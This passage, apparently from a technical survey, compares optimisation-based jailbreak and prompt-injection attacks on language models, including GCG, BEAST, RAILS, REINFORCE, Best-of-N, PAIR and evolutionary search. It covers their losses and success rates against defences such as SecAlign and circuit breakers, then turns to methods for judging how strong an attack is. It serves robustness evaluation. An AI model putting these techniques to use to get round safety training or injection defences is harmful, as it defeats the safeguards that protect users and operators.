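BEAST, introduced by Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues (2024) in *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute*, is a beam search like the one that attacked the Yelp reviews, but it builds the suffix from left to right. At each step, it tries several next tokens for each partial suffix and keeps the versions with the lowest loss, up to a length of 40 tokens. The suffix is more readable than GCG's because BEAST chooses from tokens with high probability under the model.

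Each attack had one minute on the same graphics processor. BEAST succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot, while a gradient attack called AutoDAN succeeded on 20%. On Mistral-7B the figures were 83% and 68%. BEAST's speed helped little against Llama-2-7B, which Meta had trained more carefully to refuse. There, BEAST succeeded on 9% of requests and AutoDAN on 0%.

The time limit makes this comparison fair in one respect, but AutoDAN is a poor stand-in for gradient attacks in general, because it also tries to keep its text readable and usually takes over an hour per request on Vicuna. The test didn't include GCG. An attack counted as successful if any of five replies contained no stock refusal phrase, though human judges who checked 50 of the Vicuna replies largely agreed with this measure.

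*Jailbreaking LLMs without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) lists much lower success rates for BEAST on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, where a classifier judges whether the full reply is harmful. BEAST succeeded on 12.2% of requests to Vicuna and none to Llama-2, while GCG succeeded on 90.2% and 43.9%. On Qwen-7B, BEAST did better than GCG, with 92.6% against 80.5%. Most of these figures come from earlier publications, and the attacks did not all have the same search budget. BEAST never changes a token once it has added it, which may explain some of its failures.

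Nurlanov and colleagues' own attack, RAILS, is closer to GCG. In each round it makes 1,024 random single-token swaps, measures the loss of each new prompt and moves to the best one. To compare it with GCG, they removed RAILS's other improvements and gave both attacks a 20-token suffix, 250,000 evaluations and one final attempt. On Llama-2-7B, RAILS's random search succeeded on 42% of requests (±4 points) and GCG on 45% (±5 points).

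This result agrees with the test by Pandya and colleagues, even though one group measured the loss on a prompt injection and the other measured the success rate of jailbreaks. Each group ran the same number of exact tests with the gradient as without it. A tester who already plans to run hundreds of tests per round therefore loses little by choosing the candidates at random.

Random search is also easier to use across models that divide text into different tokens. A token gradient applies only to one model's vocabulary, so gradients from such models are hard to combine, but RAILS can test the same text on each model and add up the losses. Nurlanov and colleagues used this to find suffixes on three open models that also worked on 51.2% of requests to Google's Gemini Pro, compared with 12.5% for a version of GCG. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using several vocabularies, because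 RAILS also chose its final suffixes differently.

Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, studied small transformers trained on simple random sequences, for which they could model statistically how a prompt affects what comes next. Their method computes gradients through that statistical model instead of the transformer. It did much better than GCG on some tasks, but GCG did as well or better on others.

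### The same search with a different loss

A gradient attack may fail because the gradient poorly predicts how the loss will change, or because a lower loss doesn't reliably make the targeted model failure more likely. Shortlisting tokens at random addresses only the first problem. Pandya and colleagues also changed the loss while keeping GCG's search the same.

Pandya and colleagues attacked StruQ and SecAlign, two defences against prompt injection that train a model to ignore instructions in its data. SecAlign's developers had reported that GCG almost never succeeded against it. The usual loss measures only the probability of the target word. Pandya and colleagues reasoned that a model would follow the injected instruction if the rest of the prompt had no influence, so they searched for a suffix that directs the model's attention to that instruction.

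A language model contains many attention heads, often more than a thousand. For each new token, every head assigns weights to the earlier tokens, which determine how much each one influences that head's output. The weights of each head add up to 1. The attention loss for one head is

A = 1 − (sum of the weights on the injected order)

A head that puts a total attention weight of 0.3 on the order has a loss of 0.7, and one that puts all its attention on the order has a loss of zero. The full loss is a weighted sum of the heads' losses, with more weight on heads where a small change in attention has a large effect on the target's probability. The group left out the 75% of heads with the smallest effects.

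The attack used this loss for the first 350 rounds and the usual loss for the last 150, while ordinary GCG used the usual loss for all 500. Both attacks had the same starting suffix, shortlist size and number of tests. When the added text was longer than 20 tokens, part of it came before the injected order. The table gives the attack success rate, in per cent, against two models with SecAlign.

| Tokens the attacker may add | Llama-3-8B, usual loss | Llama-3-8B, attention first | Mistral-7B, usual loss | Mistral-7B, attention first |
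|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5 | 20 | 32.5 | 75 |
| 25 | 32.5 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 77.5 |
| 30 | 35 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| 35 | 45 | 72.5 | 70 | 82.5 |

The attention loss did better in all eight comparisons. Each percentage is based on only 40 examples, because ten of the 50 needed more memory than the group had. On Llama-3, the rise from 18 to 29 successes with 35 tokens is unlikely to be chance, but the rise from five to eight with 20 tokens could be.

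The number of tokens mattered as much as the loss. On Llama-3, ordinary GCG succeeded 12.5% of the time with 20 tokens and 45% with 35. More tokens enlarge the set of possible attacks, so a tester who reports only the 20-token result would underestimate what a real attacker can do. An attacker who controls a web page or an email can usually add far more than 35 tokens.

The two attacks used the same number of forward passes, but the attention attack took about twice as long because it has to store and process the attention weights. Pandya and colleagues didn't test whether GCG would have caught up in the extra time. They also didn't combine the attention loss with a random shortlist, so it's unclear whether the gradient is more useful with the new loss or still contributes little.

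Against StruQ, GCG alone broke 28 of 40 examples on Mistral and 23 of 40 on Llama-3. The attention attack then broke 10 of the remaining 12 on Mistral and 8 of the remaining 17 on Llama-3. This is weaker evidence for the new loss, because a second run of GCG might also have broken some of those remaining examples.

### The fixed opening and the harmful reply

For jailbreaks, the usual target is a short opening that agrees to the request, such as "Sure, here is", followed by a description of what the user asked for. Attackers use this target because they don't know in advance what a full harmful reply from the model would look like, and because a model that has begun by agreeing often continues, though not always. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) describes a GCG run on Google's Gemma 1.1 7B that gave the chosen opening a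 probability of more than 60%, but the model still completed the reply harmlessly. Xu and colleagues describe replies to programming requests that name a dangerous function and then write a safe version of it.

Geisler and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent. It can improve without making the attack stronger, like some of the losses that Tramèr and colleagues replaced in attacks on image classifiers. Even a perfect search could miss a prompt that works if the model's harmful reply begins in some other way.

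Their alternative is to maximise the harmfulness of the replies that the model actually gives:

J(x) = average of R(y) over the model's replies y to the prompt x

R(y) is a score from a second language model that judges how harmful the reply is. If the score equals the probability that the reply is harmful, J is the probability that the prompt produces a harmful reply.

The attack can't differentiate J directly, because the model chooses whole tokens at random and the judge then reads the finished text. REINFORCE, a method from 1992 that researchers often use in reinforcement learning, avoids this by using

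gradient of J ∝ average of [R(y) × gradient of ln P(y | x)]

where P(y | x) is the probability that the model gives the reply y to the prompt x. The attack samples a few replies, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. To reduce noise, it subtracts from each score the average score of the other replies. If three replies score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, their weights are 0.75, −0.30 and −0.45. The search then looks for token swaps that make the first reply more likely and the other two less likely.

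At the start of an attack, nearly every reply is a refusal, so the samples contain little information about how to make the model comply. The attack therefore adds a reply that starts with the usual opening to the set of samples, which also includes the model's most likely reply, a random one and, once the model has produced any harmful replies, the most likely of those. The fixed-opening loss is the special case in which the attack always samples the same opening and scores it 1.

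The new objective roughly doubled GCG's success rate on HarmBench requests to Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. It also raised the success rate from 2% to 50% against a version of Llama-3 with circuit breakers. This defence disrupts the model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful text. A tester who had used the standard loss would have concluded that the defence stopped nearly every attack.

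The group kept GCG's other settings the same, but its version of the attack uses more compute. In each round, the model writes several replies and the judge scores them. Every candidate swap then needs a loss for up to four replies of up to 128 tokens each, instead of one short opening. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the extra compute. Against the circuit breakers, though, the standard attack almost never succeeded, so running it for longer would probably not have closed the gap.

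RAILS, which doesn't use gradients, provides similar evidence. Its full version records every suffix it tests, then picks 100 of them, half for their low loss and half from other points in the search. It collects the model's full replies to these and uses a harmfulness classifier to choose which suffixes to submit. On Llama-2, RAILS succeeded on 42% of requests without these additions and 80% with them. Selecting only by lowest loss succeeded in about 78% of validation cases, compared with 86% for the mixed selection, so some suffixes with a higher loss worked where those with the lowest loss did not.

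RAILS also changes the loss. The usual loss can fall because later tokens of the target opening become more likely, even if the model would never write the first one. RAILS adds a large penalty from the first point where the model's most likely reply departs from the target, so the search has to get the early tokens right first. The penalty made little difference once the attack also chose its suffixes by their full replies, and RAILS still succeeded on 77% of requests without it.

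### Evidence that gradients help

The success of relaxed PGD is good evidence that token gradients contain useful information, because the gradient alone determines each step. When Geisler and colleagues compared three attacks on Vicuna-7B with 60 seconds per prompt, relaxed PGD succeeded on 87% of requests, GCG on 83% and GBDA on 40%. GBDA's steps take about as long as relaxed PGD's, so most of the difference between the two must come from how they handle the mixtures of tokens.

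The comparison matches the attacks on time, but relaxed PGD processed 25 prompts in parallel, and its time per prompt is the total divided by 25. The comparison is less informative about models that are harder to break than Vicuna, on which GCG succeeded for most requests despite completing only about 0.3 rounds per second, or 18 in a minute. The test also had no version without gradients, so it shows that gradients can guide an attack, but not that they do better than an equally fast random search.

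Xu and colleagues found that GCG could make better use of the gradient. GCG's estimate depends on both the direction and the length of a swap, so a distant token can rank highly even if it lies in a poor direction. Their method, TAO-Attack, first selects the tokens closest to the direction of steepest descent, then favors those with a larger predicted effect. In the two-number example, the nearby token lies exactly in that direction and the distant one is about 27 degrees away from it, so TAO-Attack ranks the nearby token first.

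On Llama-2-7B, the new ranking raised the success rate from 55% to 65% and lowered the average number of rounds from 702 to 620. Since the search procedure was otherwise very similar, this suggests that the gradient has some value. But all the rates in this test are multiples of 5%, so it may have used as few as 20 requests, in which case the new ranking succeeded on only two more. The test also didn't include a random shortlist for comparison.

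Changing the loss had a larger effect. Xu and colleagues added a penalty for refusals that follow the opening:

L₁ = −ln P(opening | prompt) + 0.2 × ln P(refusal | prompt and opening)

The second term falls as the refusal becomes less likely, so the search favours prompts after which the model agrees and doesn't go on to refuse. With this loss and a more simply worded target, the success rate rose from 65% to 100% and the average number of rounds fell to 261. A further penalty on harmless continuations lowered the average to 243. Each round took 7% to 25% longer than in I-GCG, an earlier improved version of GCG, but this increase is small compared with the number of rounds saved.

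In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) asked how accurate the gradient needs to be. They trained a linear formula to predict the gradient from the model's internal state during the forward pass, so the attack needs no backward pass. The table gives GCG's attack success rate (%) with exact and predicted gradients.

| Model and set of requests | Exact gradient | Predicted gradient |
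|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, HarmBench | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 49.4 | 50.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, HarmBench | 17.2 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, JailbreakBench | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, JailbreakBench | 60.0 | 69.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, JailbreakBench | 21.0 | 21.0 |

All the differences are within the margin of error. With predicted gradients, the attack found 2 to 2.4 times as many successful prompts per second wherever it found any, not counting the time to train the formula.

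This result has two possible explanations. An approximation that takes little compute may keep most of the gradient's value, or the shortlist may hardly matter, as Pandya and colleagues found, in which case a less accurate one would work equally well. The attack succeeded much more often than random suffixes, but those were single guesses with no testing or selection. A comparison with a random shortlist, put through the same exact tests, would have separated the two explanations.

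Another of their experiments supports the second explanation. They ran ordinary PGD, which follows the gradient without testing alternatives, directly on the prompt's embeddings. On HarmBench, ten steps with exact gradients succeeded on 72.1% of requests to Qwen2.5-3B and 49.3% to Llama-2-7B. With predicted gradients, the attack succeeded on only 18.7% and 15.4%. So the prediction was poor enough to greatly weaken an attack that depends on the gradient, while GCG did as well as before. The comparison isn't exact, because GCG used a separate formula, trained on suffixes from earlier GCG runs, that may have been more accurate.

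## Testing the search on cases with known answers

When an attack finds no failures, the tester needs to know whether the attack could have found any. The tester can check this by running the same attack on a case where a failing input is known to exist. If the attack misses that input, it could have missed failures in the real model too.

A known-answer test doesn't need a better attack for comparison. The warning signs of masked gradients, by contrast, depend on an attack producing a suspicious result. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, calls those signs "quite crude tools". One of Gomes's CIFAR-10 networks had 77.0% accuracy under a one-step gradient attack and 0.0% under PGD at the same limit, which exposed the masking only because PGD worked.

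### What follows from a missed failure

The argument has four premises:

1. In the test case, at least one input in the allowed set makes the model fail.
2. The attack runs with the same settings and search budget as in the real evaluation.
3. The attack finds no failure.
4. Failures in the real model, if it has any, are at least as hard for this attack to find.

If an attack misses a failure in a test case that is a fair stand-in for the real model, it would probably have found nothing in the real model either, whether or not that model was robust. A tester can prove that the test case contains a failure and observe that the attack missed it. But the tester has to judge whether the test case is a fair stand-in, and most objections to these tests are about that judgement.

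A failed test shows a problem with the attack, but it doesn't show whether the model is robust. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) compares a failed test to an error in a mathematical proof. The theorem may still be true, but the flawed proof gives no reason to believe it.

The value of an unsuccessful attack can be put in numbers. Let r be the probability, before the attack, that the model has no failure on a given example, and let d be the chance that the attack finds a failure when one exists. If the attack finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives

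P(no failure) = r / [r + (1 − r)(1 − d)]

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has no failure of the kind being searched for. If the search has a 95% chance of finding such a failure when one exists, an unsuccessful search raises the probability that the model has none to 95%. If the search has only a 10% chance of finding one, that probability rises only to 53%. Testing the search on models with known failures is a way to estimate its chance of finding them.

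### Planted failures in image classifiers

Zimmermann and colleagues plant the failures by replacing the last layer of the classifier. For each test image, their test works as follows:

1. Make two groups of randomly altered copies. The inner group, which includes the original, stays well within the permitted change. The boundary group uses all of it.
2. Run both groups through every layer of the network except the last, and leave those layers as they are.
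3. Train a new last layer to tell the two groups apart. If it can't do so perfectly, skip the image.
4. Rescale the new layer so that its scores cover the same range as the original's, because very large or very small scores can weaken an attack.
5. Run the original attack on the new network, starting from the original image.

Every boundary picture is now a known failure, because it lies within the permitted change and gets a different label from the original. The attack's test score is the share of images on which it finds a failure, and the group set the pass mark at 95%. Most of the network is unchanged, so anything in those layers that misleads the attack is still there.

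The test is too easy if failures fill so much of the allowed set that even a poor attack finds one. The researchers therefore also try random pictures, about as many as the attack used queries, and the attack has to do much better than this random search. To make the test harder, they move the dividing line between the two groups of pictures closer to the boundary pictures, which shrinks the failing region. On one defence, this lowered the scores of two weak attacks, while a stronger one still found every planted failure. The weak attacks had left the real defence with 32.32% and 8.16% accuracy, and the stronger one left it with 0.71%.

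Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of the 11 defences concerned. Nobody had yet broken the other two, and the test led the group to the mistakes in those two evaluations.

For one defence, the original attack found a planted failure only 4% of the time. The cause was a programming error that made some layers keep updating their internal averages, so the network changed while the attack was running. With the error fixed and the number of PGD steps raised from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted failure, and the defence's accuracy under attack fell from a reported 60.15% to at most 1%.

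The other defence used a detector to reject suspicious pictures, so a planted failure has to get past the detector. But a detector built for a different task may reject hardly anything, so an attack that ignores it could still pass the test. The group therefore added an inverted test, in which the attack must find a failure that the detector rejects. Because the original attack ignored the detector, it scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector scored 99% and reduced the defence's accuracy from a reported 99% to below 12%.

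All 13 evaluations had overestimated robustness, so the 11 in 13 result measures how often the test detects a weak evaluation, not how many published evaluations are weak.

The two flawed evaluations that passed show why passing the test doesn't prove that an attack is strong. In one, the attack pushed each picture away from the label the model had predicted, rather than the correct label. This sometimes corrected the mistake when the model had already mislabeled the picture. The test could not expose this error because the modified network always labels the original picture correctly. In the other, the test was too easy, and random pictures succeeded more than 75% of the time.

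An attack that fails the test can still be useful. For four of the defences, the improved attacks that later broke them also scored below 95%. These attacks found many real failures, but they may not have been the best possible.

### Brute force and language models

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) applied the same reasoning to chatbots in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* They first ran ARCA and GBDA, two of the gradient attacks on text described earlier, against three language models. The attacker could change up to 30 tokens in a user's message, before or after the question, and tried to make the model produce a toxic phrase. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent.

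| Model | ARCA, before the question | GBDA, before the question | ARCA, after the question | GBDA, after the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, an older model with no chat training | 67 | 12 | 84 | 16 |
| LLaMA, with no training to avoid harm | 2 | 1 | 61 | 10 |
| Vicuna, trained to avoid toxic replies | 6 | 0 | 8 | 1 |

Although the last row suggests that Vicuna's training worked, a low success rate could just mean that the attack couldn't control the model from a distance. When the changed tokens came before the question, LLaMA resisted the attack at least as well as Vicuna, even though nobody had trained LLaMA to avoid toxic text.

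The group built test cases on GPT-2. They took short pieces of text from Wikipedia, put many token sequences in front of each one, and recorded what the model wrote next. Where there were too many sequences to try them all, they tried a million random ones. After "Barack", for example, GPT-2 almost always writes "Obama". But if the text before it is "The first name [", the model is likely to close the bracket instead. The group kept pieces of text that had such rare exceptions and made the rarest continuation the target. They fixed its prevalence, the share of sequences that produced it, at about one in a million.

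The targets are harmless, and each has at least one known solution. The two attacks, ARCA and GBDA, could change 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens, and any sequence that produced the target counted as a solution. ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens as the known solution needed, ARCA still solved only 30.6% and GBDA 9.5%.

The procedure follows *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), which recommends that anyone testing a defence with random parts also test a version without them. Carlini and colleagues likewise removed the randomness from the models' replies, so a prompt that worked once would always work.

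They then attacked four models that accept pictures as well as text. PGD on the pixels made all four produce the chosen toxic text every time. This search was much easier because pixels can change gradually and the attack had no tight limit on how far they could change. The result still showed that the language model inside such a system could produce harmful text. The group conjectured that a better text attack would do the same to models that read only text.

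Weeks later, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that GCG made Vicuna comply with 99 of 100 harmful requests. GCG also made Vicuna output 88 of 100 harmful strings exactly, while GBDA managed none. The two papers used different targets, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But GBDA did about equally badly against Vicuna in both, and GCG's success confirms that Vicuna had failures that the earlier attacks could not find.

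### What the brute-force cases can support

Brute force solves 100% of the GPT-2 cases, but only because Carlini and colleagues selected the cases from its successes. If a target has a prevalence of one in a million, a fresh set of a million random sequences contains at least one solution with probability

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

Even that may be too high. A target that appeared once in a million tries may be rarer than one in a million, because the selection favours targets that appeared by luck.

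The experiment shows that ARCA and GBDA miss most of these failures, regardless of how much computation it took to find them. It doesn't show that brute force is the better search, because a fair comparison would also give each method the same search budget. With 10,000 tries, random sampling would solve about 1% of such cases, so an attack that solved 11.1% with 10,000 model calls would be far better than random.

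A stronger objection concerns the fourth premise, that failures in the real model are at least as hard to find as those in the test cases. ARCA made GPT-2 produce toxic phrases in 67% to 84% of attempts but solved only 11.1% of the brute-force cases. The test cases for GPT-2 were much harder than the real task, so a tester who estimated d from them would have underestimated the attack.

Carlini and colleagues argue that GPT-2 is easier to attack than a model with safety training, so an attack that fails on GPT-2 is unlikely to succeed on a harder model. Their results support the claim that GPT-2 is easier to attack, since ARCA did far better against it than against Vicuna. But the difficulty of finding a failure also depends on the target output, and a rare closing bracket may be easier or harder to produce than a toxic phrase. If ARCA's 11.1% success rate carried over to Vicuna, an unsuccessful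 attack would raise the probability that Vicuna is robust from 50% to only 53%.

An attack that passes the test may find rare continuations in GPT-2 but still miss a jailbreak that depends on a long, persuasive story, because the test cases included nothing like it. Carlini and colleagues say only that a reliable attack should "at a minimum" pass their test.

### Exact solvers as a yardstick

An exact solver can find the real failures of small image classifiers, so testers don't have to plant any. Tjeng and colleagues compared their solver with PGD on a range of networks. For five networks not mentioned earlier, the table gives the percentage of test images with a failure within the permitted change per pixel. The solver had 20 minutes per image, and any image on which it ran out of time counts only towards the upper limit.

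| Network and limit | Found by PGD | Found by solver | Solver's upper limit | Upper limit from earlier certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.2 | 9.54 | 10.68 | 10.68 | 17.50 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 22.70 | 25.79 | 25.79 | 35.03 |
| MNIST, another training method, ε = 0.1 | 11.51 | 14.36 | 30.81 | 34.77 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 48.23 | 49.84 | 50.20 | 53.59 |
| CIFAR-10, larger network, ε = 8/255 | 76.52 | 77.29 | 77.60 | 78.52 |

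PGD's estimate was within two percentage points of the true worst-case failure rate on both CIFAR-10 networks. On the third network, the solver left so many images undecided that PGD's estimate could be anywhere from 3 to 19 points too low.

The largest of these networks has 107,496 units, but training affects the solver's speed more than size does. Two MNIST networks with the same design took 3.5 and 136 seconds per image because their developers had trained them differently. The solver is fast when it can prove that most units stay on, or stay off, for every permitted change to the image. It therefore works best on networks whose training made them easy to verify, and such networks may not be typical.

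In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used a solver to find the smallest change to an image that makes a network give a chosen wrong label. They compared it with the smallest change that a strong gradient attack could find. They tested ten MNIST digits, with nine wrong labels each, on a network with 72 hidden units.

The solver finished on only 38 of the 90 cases. On those, the gradient attack needed an average change of 0.042 per pixel, and the true minimum averaged 0.038. On a version of the network trained against PGD, the solver finished on 81 cases, where the attack averaged 0.211 and the true minimum averaged 0.193. In both sets of cases, the true minimum was on average about 12% smaller than the change the attack found.

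An error of 12% can change the test result when the nearest failure is just inside the limit on allowed changes. If a tester permits changes of up to 0.040, and the nearest failure is at 0.038 but the attack finds nothing closer than 0.042, the tester will wrongly count the image as robust. This fits Tjeng and colleagues' finding that PGD did worst when the nearest failure was close to the edge of the allowed set.

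Some errors were much larger. On the network trained against PGD, the true minimum for an image of a nine was between 21% and 47% smaller than the attack's result. The gradient had led the search away from the nearest failure and towards a more distant one. Starting with a few random steps didn't help much. Gradient descent did find the known answer when the group first moved the image a little towards it, but an attacker who didn't know the answer would have had no way of finding that starting point.

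### Certificates and the undecided remainder

Certificates limit the true failure rate from the other side:

share the attack broke ≤ true failure rate ≤ 1 − share certified

Images that are neither broken nor certified are undecided. In *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019) measured how many images were broken and how many were certified under rotations and similar changes. Their attack tried 100 random changes to each image and kept the worst. The percentages in the table are out of the images that each network classified correctly before any change.

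| Network and permitted changes | Broken | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 0.0 | 87.8 | 12.2 |
| MNIST, shifts up to 2 pixels each way | 1.0 | 77.0 | 22.0 |
| MNIST, small changes of size, angle, contrast and brightness | 0.0 | 34.0 | 66.0 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 10.8 | 87.8 | 1.4 |

For almost every CIFAR-10 image, either the attack finds a failure or the certificate rules one out, so a better search could raise the measured failure rate by at most 1.4 points. On the MNIST network in the third row, the attack found no failures, but the true failure rate could be as high as 66%.

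The method, called DeepG, works on one pixel at a time. In the group's example, a pixel has brightness 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44 when the picture rotates by 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians. The program draws a line just below these points, at 1.07 − 0.9φ, where φ is the angle. The true brightness may dip below the line between the tested angles, but the program calculates how fast the brightness could change and uses this to prove that the dip is at most 0.10. It therefore lowers the line to 0.97 − 0.9φ, and draws another line above the points in the same way. A second program then tries to prove that the network is right for every picture whose pixels all lie between their lines.

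That set contains every permitted rotation, but also many pictures that no rotation could produce, because each pixel's value can fall anywhere between its two lines regardless of the others. If the network might misclassify one of these extra pictures, the proof fails even if the network classifies every permitted rotation correctly, so an undecided image is not evidence of a hidden failure.

In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) show how much of the remainder can come from such loose limits. They rewrote DeepG to run on graphics processors and tested it on Balunović and colleagues' networks. When they split the MNIST rotations into ranges of 6 degrees, they certified 86 of the 98 images the network classified correctly (the 87.8% in the table). With ranges of 1 degree, the lines fit more closely and they certified all 98, so the random attack's result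 of zero was very probably correct.

This took 0.40 seconds per image, compared with 211 seconds for the original program. Progress is slower on harder images. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 18% of images against rotations of up to 5 degrees.

### Attacks on embeddings

Attackers can also run PGD directly on a language model's embeddings, which is easier than choosing tokens. Ciosek and colleagues did this, and the picture attack by Carlini and colleagues was similar, because the system converts a picture into embeddings before the language model processes it.

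But this enlarges the allowed set. Let T be the embeddings that real text can produce and E the set of all possible embeddings. Since T is a small part of E,

worst case over T ≤ worst case over E

worst case found by an attack on E ≤ worst case over E

A successful embedding attack shows that E contains a failure, though that failure may not correspond to any text. An unsuccessful attack doesn't rule out failures in T, because it tests only some of the inputs in E. A certificate for all of E would rule them out, because E includes T.

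Suppose each embedding is a single number and the only tokens are at 0, 1 and 2. If a model fails only between 0.4 and 0.6, an embedding attack can succeed even though no token causes a failure. If another model fails only between 1.9 and 2.1, the token at 2 causes a failure. Trying all three tokens would find this failure, but a gradient search that starts at 0 may miss it by stopping at a low peak in the search objective at 0.5.

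Earlier results suggest that this happens in practice. On Llama-2-7B, Ciosek and colleagues' embedding attack succeeded on about half of the HarmBench requests, while RAILS found working text for 80%. The two tests had different budgets and changed different parts of the prompt, but a tester who treated the embedding result as an upper limit for text attacks would have badly underestimated them.

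## Jailbreaks found by sampling, by other models and by people

The token attacks described so far mostly leave the harmful request as it is and change about 20 tokens around it. People who jailbreak chatbots usually rewrite the request. They put it in a story, give the model a role to play, offer it a reason to help, or approach the subject over several messages. Even a perfect search over suffixes would not find these attacks, because they aren't in the set it searches.

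### What a short suffix leaves out

Let A be every message made of a fixed request and a 20-token suffix, B every message of up to 500 tokens, and C every conversation made of such messages. B contains A and C contains B, so

worst case over A ≤ worst case over B ≤ worst case over C

A better gradient or more compute may find a failure that the search missed in A, but no improvement to the search over A will find failures that are only in B or C.

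An attacker could let GCG change all 500 tokens of a message instead of only 20, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that would enlarge the search space from 10^100 strings to about 10^2,500. GCG also changes one token at a time. Turning a blunt request into a convincing story takes hundreds of changes, and most of the intermediate versions would be nonsense that works no better than the original. A person or a language model can write a complete, readable message in one step. Readable messages are a tiny but promising part of the larger search space. In a conversation, the attacker can also read each reply before writing the next message, and the model's earlier replies become part of its input.

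Searches for readable text also miss failures. B contains the strings of word fragments and punctuation that GCG produces, but few people would think of typing them.

### Repeated random variation

The simplest black-box search sends the same request many times with small random changes, such as altered characters, and stops at the first harmful reply. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes et al., 2024) introduced this method, where N is the number of attempts. It needs only the model's replies and a way to judge them. Like the random draws in the rotation experiments, it doesn't use failed attempts to choose later ones.

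*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) gives a formula for estimating its success rate from stored attempts. If k of M attempts at a request succeeded, the chance that N of them, picked at random, include at least one success is

P = 1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from M. If two of 100 attempts succeeded, ten attempts have a 19% chance of including a success and 50 attempts have a 75% chance. The paper warns that this describes a real attacker's chances only if the attempts genuinely differ. Either the changes to the prompt or the system under attack must be random. Otherwise, a hundred attempts are the same attempt a hundred times.

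Much of the method's success comes from randomness in the replies. Hughes and colleagues took prompts that had worked once and resubmitted each one 100 times. At the usual level of randomness, the prompts produced harmful replies only 30% of the time for text, 25% for pictures and 15% for audio. A worst-case test should count these failures, since an attacker needs only one harmful reply, but a tester who tries each prompt once would miss many of them.

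Testers want to predict from a few hundred attempts what an attacker could do with many thousands. This is difficult because some requests are much harder to jailbreak than others. If every request had a 1% chance of success per attempt, 37% of requests would not have been jailbroken after 100 attempts, and only 0.004% after 1,000. If half the requests had a 1% chance and the other half a 0.01% chance, the figures would be 68% and 45%. Hughes and colleagues reported that the success rate follows a power law in the number of attempts, which testers could extend to larger budgets. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that the success rate does not follow a clean power law, so such forecasts are less certain than they seemed.

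A random search can also build on its earlier attempts. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) put the request in a hand-written template and randomly changed tokens in a suffix. They kept a change if it made an agreeing reply more likely. This search needs the probabilities of reply tokens, which some companies don't provide, but it needs no gradients.

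### Searches that write whole messages

In PAIR, an attack from 2023, one language model writes a prompt, receives the target's reply and a score, and revises the prompt. TAP extends this to a tree, trying several revisions of each prompt and dropping the weakest branches. AutoDAN starts from jailbreaks that people wrote and evolves them with a genetic algorithm. (It shares only its name with the gradient attack that BEAST outperformed.)

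Nasr and colleagues combined evolutionary search with an attacker model. Their program keeps a pool of candidate texts, gives Gemini 2.5 Pro some of them with their results, and prompts it to write better ones. It tries each new text on the target, and another language model scores the outcome from 1 to 10. These scores can show progress before the first success, which a verdict of success or failure could not. To keep the pool varied, the program groups candidates by length and diversity and keeps the best in each group.

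They also used reinforcement learning, which changes the attacker model itself. The attacker had five tries per session and saw the target's reply and a score after each one. They ran 32 sessions per example and adjusted the attacker's weights to favour whatever had scored well. The attacker was a model without safety training, which most outside testers don't have.

People run a similar loop of trying, reading and revising. The table compares what each search needs.

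| Search | What it changes | Feedback | Access to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | A short suffix | Gradient and loss for a chosen reply | Parameters |
| Random suffix search | A short suffix | Probability of a chosen reply | Reply probabilities |
| Best-of-N | Surface details of the request | Whether the reply is harmful | Replies |
| PAIR and TAP | The whole message | The reply and a model's score | Replies |
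| Evolutionary search (Nasr and colleagues) | The whole injected text | The system's replies and actions, and a model's score | Replies and actions, plus a filter's score if there is one |
| Reinforcement learning (Nasr and colleagues) | The whole message or injected text | The reply and a score based partly on probabilities | Replies and reply probabilities |
| People | The message or the conversation | Whatever the interface shows | Usually replies |

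A search without gradients can still optimise the wrong objective. In an attack on the StruQ defence, the reinforcement learner raised its score by repeating the target phrase many times. This worked because language models tend to echo repeated text, so the higher score revealed nothing about the defence.

### Comparisons from 2024

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 attacks on 33 models and defences. Every attack did poorly on at least one model, but no model resisted them all. The table gives the attack success rate, in per cent, on the benchmark's 200 standard requests. The last column shows results for a fixed set of jailbreak templates that people had shared online.

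| Model | GCG | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN | Human templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 34.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
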